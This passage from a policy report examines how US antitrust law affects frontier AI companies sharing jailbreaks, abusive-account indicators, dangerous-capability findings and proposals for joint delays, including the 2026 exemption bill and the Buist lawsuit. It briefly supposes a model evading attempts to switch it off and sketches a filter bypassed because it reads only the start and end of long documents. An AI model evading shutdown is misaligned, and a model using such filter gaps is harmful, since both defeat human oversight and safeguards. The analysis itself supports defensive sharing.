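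Averaging the data and using a consultant did not protect the oil companies at that stage, because they could obtain figures drawn from as few as three competitors. Sonia Sotomayor, then a judge on the appeals court, also gave weight to the fact that the companies had not shared the data with their employees or the public. PLANSPONSOR's *Salary Data Practices Fuel Antitrust Lawsuit* quotes her observation that giving the data to employees could have reduced the harm. An employee who knows what other companies pay can ask for more.

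### A checklist for a message to a competitor

These cases give a company's lawyer five things to check.

| What to check | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Market structure | Many sellers, with products that differ | A few large sellers, with near-identical products |
| Kind of information | Technical facts, such as how an attack works | Prices, output, costs, customers or business plans |
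| Age | Months or years old | Current, or about the future |
| Specificity | Averages across many companies | One company's product, customer or factory |
| Recipients | Anyone, including customers | Competitors only |

No single answer settles a case, and the US Department of Justice has opposed attempts to turn any of them into a fixed rule. In the turkey case, Agri Stats, a company that collects data from meat producers, seemed to argue that courts should presume such information exchanges lawful. The department replied that no such presumption exists and that even exchanging only averages can break the law.

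Agri Stats' business is an example of what the checklist is meant to catch. Each week it took figures directly from the accounts of competing meat producers, checked them, and sold the producers detailed reports on one another. It refused to sell those reports to supermarkets or restaurants. The settlement notice, *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (Federal Register, 2026), cites a finding by the government's economist that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 per cent after producers stopped taking part. The proposed settlement would require Agri Stats to stop its sales reports, use data at least 45 days old on average, replace most company-level figures with averages, and offer most of what remains to the public.

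None of these fixes would work for AI safety. A jailbreak that is 45 days old has probably done its damage, jailbreaks from six companies can't be meaningfully averaged, and selling a jailbreak publicly would help attackers. A useful warning has to be current, specific and usually limited to a few recipients, and these are the same features that make courts distrust an information exchange.

The structure of the market also seems to add to the antitrust risk. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, and entering the market costs far more than building a box plant. But frontier models differ from one another in ways that boxes and wallboard don't, which makes it harder for the companies to coordinate on price.

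The FTC has advised companies that whether an information exchange is reasonable depends mainly on the kind of information they share. Its main concerns are prices, costs, output, customers and strategic plans, and information about a jailbreak falls into none of these categories.

### Why "it was for safety" is a weak defence

Under the rule of reason, a company sued over an information exchange gains little by arguing that it was protecting the public, because the court weighs effects on competition, and public safety is not a competitive benefit.

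The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which Lumen Learning's *Cases* (2014) reproduces. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead customers to pick the cheapest engineer and end up with dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument without deciding whether it was true. It reasoned that Congress, in passing the Sherman Act, had assumed that competition improves quality and safety as well as price, so an industry that believes it is an exception has to persuade Congress rather than a court.

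The usual argument for AI companies slowing down together is that competition makes them cut corners on safety, which is very close to what the engineers argued. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people at the Law Reform Institute, concedes that public safety justifications "do not fare well" even under the rule of reason. They have a reason to stress the problem, since they advised on a bill introduced in July 2026 to create an exemption, but the case law supports them on this point.

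Safety can still help a defendant who can describe it as a benefit to competition. If two companies exchange jailbreaks, both end up with better products, and customers who care about security have two decent options instead of one. A court can weigh that benefit, but it may never need to, because the plaintiff must first either present evidence of actual harm, such as higher prices, or show that the companies have market power and that the exchange could harm competition. A plaintiff would probably struggle to do either with a list of jailbreaks.

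The companies would face greater legal risk if they shared so much that they stopped investing in safeguards. In the Agri Stats notice, the government says companies have less reason to innovate when competitors can quickly copy the result. A developer that has spent two years building a better filter may want to use it as a selling point for its model. An agreement to share every improvement in safeguards could weaken that competition, while an agreement to report faults probably wouldn't.

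### Four messages

Suppose that companies A and B both sell frontier models. In one week, A's head of security sends B the following:

- (a) a prompt that gets past the safeguards on A's model and may work on B's
- (b) the network addresses and other indicators behind 40 accounts that A has closed for trying to write malicious code
- (c) a warning that A's next model can break into industrial control systems without help, and that A will launch it on 14 March
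- (d) a proposal that neither company release a model with this ability before the summer

The jailbreak is the easiest case. The information is current, concerns one company's product, and has gone only to a competitor, but B learns nothing from it about A's prices or plans. B learns that A's safeguards have a flaw. B's sales staff might use that against A if they found out, but that would be ordinary competition. The remaining risk comes from companies that weren't told. Singh, a critic of private security alliances between large technology companies, argues that members gain an advantage when they can secure their products before smaller rivals hear about a flaw. A small developer might consider suing if it suffered an attack that all the Forum's members had known about for a month. The Forum could best answer that complaint by admitting more companies.

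The account indicators need more care because they concern customers. A court would probably look to a 1925 case about cement manufacturers, who sold builders cement at a set price for particular jobs. Some builders ordered more than the job needed to get extra cement cheaply, and the manufacturers exchanged details of the contracts to catch them. The US Supreme Court held that such exchanges were not in themselves unlawful, and in *Container* it distinguished the cement makers from the box makers because the cement makers had been protecting themselves against fraud. People who open accounts under false names to misuse a model are a fair modern equivalent of those builders.

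The precedent would protect A only if the indicators were really about abuse. If A's message also listed how much each account spent, or the discount it had negotiated, B would receive ordinary customer information along with the security warning. A might also flag an account by mistake. For example, one of the 40 might belong to a start-up that was sending thousands of odd queries to test its own product. If B looks into the account and blocks it, B has made its own decision, but if A and B have agreed that an account closed by one will be closed by both, the start-up can allege a group boycott, which courts sometimes condemn per se.

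A should probably tell B about the next model's dangerous ability, but it should leave out the release date. The ability is a technical finding that B needs to test its own models. The date is a business plan, and Felstead gives projected release dates as an example of commercially sensitive material that could soften competition. If B knows that A has nothing coming before 14 March, it can put off a price cut planned for February. B doesn't need the date for safety, since it can begin testing today whenever A launches.

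Even without the date, B learns that A has an unreleased model with an unusual ability, and it may guess the rest. A could send the finding through the Forum's staff and ask them to remove its name, or send it to B's security team on condition that they share it only with people who need it. Neither step guarantees legal protection, as the oil companies found when they used a consultant, but both make it easier to show that the exchange had nothing to do with sales.

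The proposal to delay is different in kind because it is a request that B do something. If B accepts, two competitors have agreed to keep a product off the market, and a court may well treat this as a limit on output and condemn it per se. Felstead considers a scheme in which developers sign a contract to pause whenever tests find a dangerous ability, and sees a "considerable risk" of that outcome. Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason instead, either because an arrangement is unfamiliar or because competitors must cooperate for the product to exist, as sports teams must. An independent auditor with objective tests might strengthen the companies' argument. But they would still be asking a judge to accept less competition for the sake of safety, and the engineers' case is a precedent against that.

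Saying nothing is also risky for B. Silence alone isn't an agreement, and companies that independently behave alike haven't broken section 1. But if B ignores the message and then postpones its launch to the summer, a plaintiff will cite both facts as evidence of an agreement, and needs only to persuade a court that one was more likely than not. B's lawyer would probably want it to refuse in writing. A could be liable even if B refuses, because the FTC has used a separate statute against companies that invited competitors to collude.

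Company A can delay its own model whenever it likes and tell the public why. If Company B reads the announcement and decides to wait too, without any understanding between them, the companies have not made an agreement. They also don't violate antitrust law if a statute requires both to wait. In practice, it can be hard to distinguish sharing information from making an agreement. A shares information if it tells B about a problem it found and suggests that B test for it. A also shares information, though of a more sensitive kind, if it tells B that it is holding back its model until it fixes the problem. If B replies that it will do the same, the two companies may have made an agreement.

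### Official guidance, given and withdrawn

A similar problem arose in the early 2010s, when lawyers were advising companies that sharing details of cyberattacks with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC issued a joint statement that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes the agencies' reasoning that cyber threat information is usually very technical, unlike prices or business plans, and that sharing it is highly unlikely to reduce competition.

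The same reasoning fits the jailbreak and the account indicators well. But the statement is about cyber threats, and a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to culture a pathogen isn't obviously one. In 2015, Congress added an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in reading that exemption broadly enough to cover AI safety research, but would prefer a new law.

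For many years, the agencies' policy statements on health care, which lawyers in other industries also used, gave similar guidance. They described a "safety zone" for exchanges that the agencies would not normally challenge. According to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Statement of Interest States Information Sharing Among Competitors Warrants Closer Scrutiny* (2024), the zone covered information that was historical, anonymous and handled by a third party. The Ohio Attorney General's *The Antitrust Risk of Competitor Information Exchange* gives public purchasers a similar rule of thumb, in which the information must be at least three months old.

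The Department of Justice withdrew the statements, which had provided a safe harbour for sharing information, in February 2023. The FTC followed in July, a week before the companies pledged at the White House to share more information. JD Supra's *Department of Justice Signals Increased Scrutiny for Information Sharing* reports that the Department said the documents no longer served their purpose and did not indicate whether it would replace them. In October 2024 the US Department of Justice (2024) told a court hearing a case against pork producers that information sharing alone can violate section 1.

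In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their 2000 *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which they considered out of date. The guidelines had set out safety zones of their own and explained how officials would analyse a joint project. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who later became its chair, dissented from the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement.

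AI companies probably lost less through these withdrawals than it seems. The safety zone for information exchanges required information to be at least three months old, so it never covered warnings about new jailbreaks. The general safety zone in the 2000 guidelines applied to competitors with a combined market share of no more than 20 per cent, and the Forum's members surely have more. The companies did lose an official explanation that a cautious lawyer could cite when approving a project. The OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026) explains that loose rules can help cartels, while strict ones can discourage useful cooperation. Withdrawing guidance without replacing it also tends to discourage useful cooperation, even if the law stays the same.

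### Asking for permission

A company that wants more certainty before it shares anything can ask the Department of Justice for a *business review letter* or the FTC for an *advisory opinion*. Companies that have signed a research contract can also notify both agencies under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993.

| Route | Speed | What the company gets | What it doesn't get |
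|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Often months | The Department's view of the plan and whether it intends to challenge it | Immunity from a later federal case, or from states and private plaintiffs |
| FTC advisory opinion | Often months | The FTC's view of the plan | Protection from states and private plaintiffs |
| Notification under the 1993 Act | A filing within 90 days of signing the contract | Liability for actual damages only, instead of three times as much | Immunity from lawsuits, or cover for limits on output |

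The Department of Justice can move faster. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it aimed to answer requests for clearance within a week of receiving the necessary information, and it issued letters clearing several joint efforts by medical suppliers to get protective equipment and medicines to hospitals. Singh cites these letters as a model for AI security alliances. Such a letter makes a federal case much less likely but doesn't rule one out.

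All of the routes are too slow to help a researcher who has just found a dangerous jailbreak. Just Security makes this complaint about the letters and opinions, and adds that the 1993 Act will rarely help because safety work moves too fast for formal contracts. That is true of a single message between two researchers, but less convincing for a standing arrangement. A company doesn't need clearance for each jailbreak if it has clearance for the rules under which it sends them. The Forum's members also did sign a contract, after a year of negotiation, and in that time they could probably have obtained a business review letter.

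The 1993 Act also looks more useful here than the complaint suggests. It covers contracts to collect, exchange and analyse research information, and requires courts to judge them under the rule of reason rather than treat them as illegal per se. Felstead thinks many kinds of joint safety research would qualify, including work on red-teaming methods. The Act does not protect the proposal to delay, and it protects sharing the launch date only if the project reasonably requires it.

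### Fear of lawsuits, or of helping a rival?

AI companies often cite antitrust law as a reason for not sharing more. In 2024 Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, frequently cite their lawyers' concerns as a major reason they don't collaborate more, and it concludes that antitrust fear is now "a central factor". Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, has testified that its members were cautious even about discussing how to identify adversarial distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

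Company lawyers have an incentive to block exchanges of information about AI risks, because they will be blamed for years if an exchange they approved leads to a lawsuit, but probably won't be criticized for blocking a useful one. Slow approval also reduces sharing. If a researcher has to wait ten days for permission to send a two-line email, many such emails will never be sent, even though almost all of them would be lawful.

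Companies that blame antitrust law for their silence benefit from that explanation. An exemption would reduce their legal risk, and citing their lawyers' advice sounds better than saying they would rather not help a competitor. Outsiders can't check what the lawyers advised, because companies keep legal advice confidential. Felstead supports an exemption but thinks that most of the safety collaboration under discussion is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. If so, the law itself can't explain much of the silence, and the antitrust explanation works only if companies are being too cautious.

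The companies are not always so cautious. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. They used only models already on the market, and Felstead suggests they may have done so for fear of antitrust law. Commercial secrecy would explain this choice equally well, since few companies want a competitor to examine a product before launch. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, access to an unreleased model to find flaws in their software and share what they learned. Singh thinks this alliance, Project Glasswing, may itself violate section 1. Anthropic went ahead anyway, which suggests that large companies will accept some antitrust risk when they want a project badly enough.

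The Forum's history also suggests that rivalry limits sharing more than fear of antitrust law does. Its 2025 agreement was supposed to deal with the antitrust problem, at least for the information it covers. If legal fear had been the main obstacle, sharing should have increased quickly after the agreement. Almost a year later, the Forum confirmed that members had used it, but gave no figures. Members may have shared a great deal in private, but legal protection doesn't remove their commercial reasons for keeping quiet about an unreleased model.

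Legal risk and commercial interest probably explain companies' silence about different kinds of information. Sharing warnings about jailbreaks and abusive accounts carries little legal risk, so a company that stays silent most likely has commercial reasons or hasn't made anyone responsible for sending them. Discussing a joint delay carries serious legal risk, and a company that refuses to do so is following sensible advice. Disclosing a dangerous ability in an unreleased model falls between these cases, and a company has both legal and commercial reasons not to do it.

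## The dispute over an antitrust exemption for AI safety work

The FTC and the Department of Justice could reduce the legal doubt about safety work between AI companies by publishing guidance on what they consider lawful, and Congress could do so by passing an exemption. Either step would help a company that wants to warn a competitor about a jailbreak. Companies that want to agree on a delay need the exemption, because guidance can't change what the Sherman Act prohibits. The public debate in 2026 has mostly been about delays, although the main bill would also protect warnings.

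### New guidance from the agencies

On 23 February 2026, the two agencies asked the public whether they should replace the guidelines on competitor collaborations that they had withdrawn in December 2024. Several respondents urged the agencies to cover AI security. Just Security lists comments from RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Law Reform Institute, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, and Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center, who was the FTC's general counsel from 2018 to 2021. RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks work on security, while Rinehart's and Abbott's institutions usually argue for lighter regulation, so support for the request extends beyond people who worry about AI.

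The agencies could put a passage on AI into the new general guidelines or issue a separate statement, as they did for cyber threats in 2014. A separate statement would probably be quicker. In it, the agencies might confirm that companies can exchange jailbreaks and signs of abusive accounts, and tell them to leave out prices and launch dates. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by early August 2026, according to Just Security. Antitrust experts were still asking for some in November.

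Officials have given companies little to rely on. In April the Trump administration pledged to help companies coordinate against distillation. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Department of Justice's antitrust division, said the same month that he wanted America to be a giant in AI but also to make sure that companies "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. A company could respond by describing its plan in a request for a business review letter, but a lawyer inclined to advise against collaborating could cite either remark.

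Antitrust guidance does not bind judges or stop states and customers from suing, and the agencies can withdraw it. These limits are serious for companies planning a joint delay. They matter much less for sharing information about a jailbreak, because that carries little legal risk and a company's lawyer mainly needs something official to cite.

### The 2015 act

Congress has passed an exemption for information sharing before. The agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats left enough doubt that Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 20 months later. Just Security, which supports a similar law for AI, concedes that the act may not have changed much about what was lawful, but the act was valuable because it gave companies certainty.

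Under the act's antitrust clause, private companies do not violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures or help one another deal with a cyber threat. Unlike guidance, the clause applies to private lawsuits and, in general, state antitrust law. The act doesn't permit price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition.

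The clause lets a developer send competitors the network addresses of hackers who try to steal its model, because the hackers are attacking a computer system. It much less clearly covers a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to culture a pathogen. The act counts a method of defeating a security control as a threat indicator, and a jailbreak defeats a kind of control. But the act addresses controls that protect computer systems and the information on them, while this safeguard protects the public from what the chatbot might explain. The case for coverage is even weaker when a company finds its own model evading attempts to switch it off, since nobody has attacked anything. A lawyer already nervous about antitrust law is unlikely to rely on the broad reading Felstead suggests.

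The act is also temporary. In February 2026 Congress extended it only to the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A House draft bill on AI would have extended it through fiscal year 2035, but Roll Call reported in June that political objections had helped hold up a long renewal. The act will therefore protect new exchanges in December 2026 only if Congress extends it beyond September.

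### What the 2026 bill would protect

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) and Representatives Bob Latta (Republican) and George Whitesides (Democrat) introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Senator Schiff's office (2026) argues in a one-page summary that current law permits companies to share information about cyber threats but has no equivalent protection for AI threats. Distillation by Chinese developers was a large part of the motive, and Senator Banks's office presented the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026).

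The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is wider than that. It lists six "covered" risks, which are the potential for an AI system to:

1. be stolen, distilled, developed or used by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an organisation one of them controls, in a way that significantly threatens national security
2. substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
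3. disrupt critical infrastructure, or take it out of its operators' control, with a likely significant impact on security or public health
4. substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for it to oversee it, restrict it or switch it off
5. improve AI autonomously, or substantially help to, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
6. be open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries

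The list includes most of what the Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share, and it has a similar gap. It covers a jailbreak for making nerve gas but normally not one for writing scripts that trick pensioners out of their savings, though the "trust and safety risks" in the 2023 pledge could well include such scams. Ordinary antitrust law probably allows companies to share the scam jailbreak anyway.

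For information sharing, the bill protects companies that exchange information or assistance about a covered risk in good faith. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend two biologists to another for a week to test a safeguard. The companies must be acting for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, though the bill's definition lets an insubstantial part of the action serve other purposes. They don't have to notify anyone, so a researcher could send a jailbreak to a competitor the same afternoon they found it. None of the existing clearance routes makes that possible without a standing arrangement.

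A company that receives information must use it for security and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. If its security team passes a warning about a competitor's unreleased model to the people who set prices, the company loses the exemption. The bill doesn't define "reasonable". Just Security points out that the exemption would be open to small developers as well as the Forum's members, but small developers may find this condition hardest to meet. A large developer can restrict the warning to a few named employees and log who opens it, while in a start-up of twelve people, the engineer who fixes the safeguards may also help decide what to charge.

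The sharing provision doesn't permit price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts, or exchanges of prices and costs. The 2015 act also rules out exchanging customer lists and plans for future competition, but the bill does not. Omitting customer lists from the prohibitions makes sense because companies can't track abusive accounts without exchanging some details about customers. It is harder to see why companies should have more freedom to exchange business plans. A company that told a competitor its launch date would still have to prove that it did so for security, which would usually be difficult.

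The exemption is an affirmative defence for everything the bill protects, so a plaintiff can still sue, and the company must then prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the bill requires. Just Security rightly presents this as a safeguard against abuse, but it also makes the bill less effective at easing fear of lawsuits than it first appears. A company's purpose is a question of fact, so a judge may be unable to dismiss the case early, and the company may have to hand over years of internal messages before it wins. Exclusive purpose would be awkward to prove for work against distillation, because a company that helps to stop Chinese copying also protects its own revenue, and a plaintiff would argue that this commercial motive was more than insubstantial.

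### Delays, and how the bill changed

The bill also protects companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. The companies' only purpose must be to reduce a covered risk, and they must first notify the head of the Department of Justice's antitrust division in writing, describing the risk and the planned restriction. The bill requires no approval and sets no waiting period, so in principle companies could begin a delay the same day they send the notice. The department must keep the notice confidential, so customers waiting for the product might never see it.

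The department can ask a court to stop the delay. It can succeed if the companies fail to prove their purpose, or if the department shows that their plan is likely to increase the covered risks overall. A plan might increase those risks if, for example, two careful developers held back their models while a careless one took their customers.

| | Warning a competitor about a jailbreak for making a pathogen | Agreeing with a competitor to delay a model | Lawsuits by states and customers |
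|---|---|---|---|
| New agency guidance | Would probably confirm that it is lawful | Little help | No protection |
| 2015 act, while in force | Doubtful | No protection | Protection for cyber threat information |
| 2026 bill | Protected if the company proves its purpose | Protected on the same condition, after notice to the department | A defence the company must prove |

The protection for delays grew in the five weeks before the bill's introduction. Latta's proposed amendment to the House defence bill of 18 June (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026) protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay, and required them to notify both the Department of Justice and the FTC. Schiff and Banks submitted a similar amendment to the Senate's defence bill, but without the notice to the FTC. The Congressional Record (2026) printed it on 13 July.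 The bill of 23 July also protects the agreement itself. Under the June wording, two companies could have safely discussed a six-month pause but been sued for agreeing to it.

The June amendment also let either agency seek an injunction if it determined that companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", even in good faith. The July bill omits this ground and gives the FTC no role. The basic protection for sharing information is nearly the same in both texts.

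The sponsors tried to attach the exemption to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year, while most separate bills never get a vote. The Senate ordered the July amendment "to lie on the table", meaning it could be considered later but had not been adopted. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year. Since Gold's September headline describes only an attempt, the provision was apparently no longer in the bill by then.

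The separate bill had nine House co-sponsors soon after its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). By early December 2026, there was no public sign that Congress had passed either this bill or a defence bill containing the exemption.

### The case against an exemption

The dispute intensified in September. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to coordinate a slower pace of development and asking the government to mediate their discussions, or at least enable them. Three days later, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for new regulation, as Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust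 exemptions*. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In 2024 he opposed withdrawing the old collaboration guidelines, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption.

In October the administration's criticism became blunter. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the charge. In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors from catching up. A pause by the leading companies would ordinarily help everyone behind them, so it would protect the leaders only if something else held the others back, such as a law requiring tests that a small developer couldn't afford. Ferguson's objection to companies asking for regulation and an exemption together is therefore stronger than an objection to the exemption alone.

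Critics of corporate power reached a similar conclusion. In the *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request "a ruse" and propose another way to organise safety talks.

These critics reasonably worry about a coordinated slowdown, since the July bill would let a few companies agree to hold back products after sending a confidential notice that nobody has to approve. But this is little reason to oppose antitrust protection for a company that shares a jailbreak with a competitor. Singh's worry that sharing favours large companies applies with or without an exemption.

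Other opponents think existing law is good enough. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would be enough. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend it more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

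The Chamber chose the experts and doesn't give a count of their answers, so the answers are weak evidence of what antitrust lawyers in general think. The experts were asked about delays, but the claim that existing law is good enough is much more convincing for information sharing. One expert pointed out that the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* arguably prevents agencies and courts from accepting less competition in return for more safety. If that is right, guidance can't make a joint delay lawful when safety is its only justification.

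### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The subscribers in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

The subscribers claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions worth less. Their main evidence, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), is that OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis each publicly agreed with the essay on the day it appeared. The subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not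 to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

The lawsuit, as Huamani describes it, challenges an alleged pact to slow down, not the exchange of jailbreaks or warnings about dangerous capabilities. One of the four defendants, SpaceXAI, wasn't a member of the Forum. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

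The public replies are weak evidence of a pact, because a chief executive can agree with an essay without agreeing to do anything. The subscribers will need facts that suggest a commitment among the companies. The July statement could help the defendants, since its signatories asked the government to act, and the subscribers say they don't object to that.

Even a weak case can discourage sharing, though. If it gets past the first stage, the subscribers' lawyers can ask for messages between the companies, which could include exchanges about safety. A cautious company may respond by reducing all contact with competitors, including contact nobody has challenged.

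The lawsuit supports one argument for a statute, that guidance alone would leave companies exposed to private plaintiffs. These plaintiffs sued in less than a week, and a favorable statement from the FTC would not have stopped them. But the July bill might not have helped these defendants either. It protects a joint delay only if the companies notify the Department of Justice first, and a public agreement among four executives would not meet that condition.

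### Would an exemption lead to more sharing?

Supporters of the bill assume that fear of antitrust law keeps companies from sharing more. Their best evidence concerns distillation. Every leading American developer has a commercial reason to stop foreign companies from copying its models this way, yet according to Meserole, the Forum's members had not even discussed how to counter it. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption, but fear of the law is a more plausible explanation for this than rivalry.

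The bill would do less to encourage warnings about dangerous capabilities, because it doesn't require companies to share anything and they would still have commercial reasons to stay silent. The Forum's members already have their 2025 agreement, so an exemption would probably matter most for developers outside the Forum, for assistance that goes beyond exchanging information, and for researchers who now have to wait for a lawyer's approval.

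Congress could pass the protection for sharing and leave out the protection for delays. This would remove the part that critics have attacked most, and hardly anyone has made a public case against exempting the exchange of jailbreaks. But a right to exchange information wouldn't let companies agree to delays. Just Security gives the example of companies that want to let the government test a new model for longer than the 30 days in a recent executive order on voluntary reviews. Each may be unwilling to wait longer unless its competitors do the same. They would still need Congress's permission to agree on a longer wait, or a law that made all of them wait.

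## Protecting secrets, personal data and dangerous details

Even with an antitrust exemption, a company that has found a jailbreak would have other reasons to keep it to itself. It may want to protect a trade secret, a customer's confidential information or its users' privacy. It may also worry about helping attackers, breaking secrecy laws or giving evidence to a regulator. These reasons usually apply to only part of what the company would share. If company A sends company B a jailbreak without the user's name, the customer's name or the chatbot's dangerous answer, B can still use it to defend itself.

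### Trade secrets and contracts

Under US law, information is a trade secret only if its secrecy makes it valuable and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. If company A describes the design of its safety filter to company B without getting a promise of confidentiality, A may permanently lose that protection. The usual safeguard is a non-disclosure agreement, in which B promises to keep the information private and use it only for an agreed purpose. A can sue if B breaks the promise, but A has to find out first, and B's engineers will still know what they learned.

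When a company shares a jailbreak, the secret is usually how its safeguards work, not the jailbreak itself. Suppose a prompt gets past company A's filter because the filter reads only the first and last pages of a long document. A can send the prompt to company B without explaining the filter, although a clever engineer at B may work out how the filter operates.

A can also use a neutral intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum has done this for jailbreaks that Anthropic had already published, so everyone knew the source. The Forum could remove A's name from an unpublished finding, but it has only six members, so B would have five candidates and could probably make a good guess at the source.

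Contracts with customers and partners raise a different problem, because a company may need the other party's consent to share information. For example, a hospital group might discover a jailbreak in a chatbot it licenses from A, under a contract that makes everything about the service confidential. A would then need the hospital group's consent to warn B, and the September 2023 version of the pledge allows for such contracts. But A can write its next contract to let it share information about attacks on its models without naming the customer. A company that still cites its contracts as an obstacle after several years of renewals has chosen not to change them.

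### Users' personal data

A chat log that records a jailbreak may also contain personal details, such as a user's illnesses, debts or marriage problems. The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies, but state and industry-specific laws apply, and the FTC can act against a company that breaks its own privacy policy. In the European Union, a company needs a lawful ground for sharing personal data. Preventing attacks can be one, but the company may share only the data needed for that purpose.

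Companies can often solve this by deleting the personal data. If a user pasted in his sister's medical records before trying a jailbreak, A can cut the records and the user's name and send the rest. Companies that rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 must do roughly this, removing personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat.

Companies can't simply delete personal data from a warning when the recipient needs that data to act on it. If company A has closed 40 accounts for trying to write malicious code, company B needs some way to recognise the same people. *Hashing* can help: A runs each email address through a formula that turns it into a fixed-length string of characters, and sends B only the strings. B runs its own users' addresses through the same formula and looks for matches. B learns which of its users A has flagged, but it can't read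 the other addresses directly.

Hashing alone does little to hide an internet address of the older, still common kind. There are only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so anyone with a decent computer can hash them all and look up the original. The companies can mix a secret key into the formula to stop outsiders from doing this, but any company with the key still could. Hashing also finds only exact matches, so it is nearly useless for the text of a jailbreak, where changing one comma produces a completely different hash. The Forum's public accounts of its channel don't mention hashing, so it is unclear whether its members use it.

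### Details that would help an attacker

An *information hazard* is true information that could help someone do harm. It is a better reason for secrecy than a trade secret because disclosing it would harm the public. Even a vague report can pose a similar risk, called an *attention hazard*. For example, a report that chatbots are good at a certain step in making a weapon may lead someone to try using one for that step.

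The usual answer is graded access, in which people who can do more with the details get more of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief dated 18 March 2025, sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers:

- **Public:** the research question, the general method, the main findings and the limits of the study.
- **Trusted networks:** detailed methods and full descriptions of how an attack might unfold. These networks include government agencies, trusted researchers and other AI developers.
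- **Private:** specific flaws in a model, its training data and private test sets, for the few people who must act on them.

Two projects supported by the AI Safety Fund are examples of how dangerous details are handled, according to the Frontier Model Forum. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed a test of whether a model can help with practical problems in virus research. The test has 322 questions, some with original photographs and microscope images, and is open to company safety teams, regulators and academics. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, which were still awaiting a review for information hazards in December 2025.

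Under graded access, the public tends to learn more about models that passed than about models that failed. The brief lists 11 kinds of information for the public tier, but four of them, including the main findings and the names of the models, may move to a more restricted tier if the results are alarming. There is good reason to restrict these details, since nobody should advertise a model that helps with pathogens. But a company can also call an embarrassing result hazardous, and the public can't easily tell whether it is.

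### Classified findings

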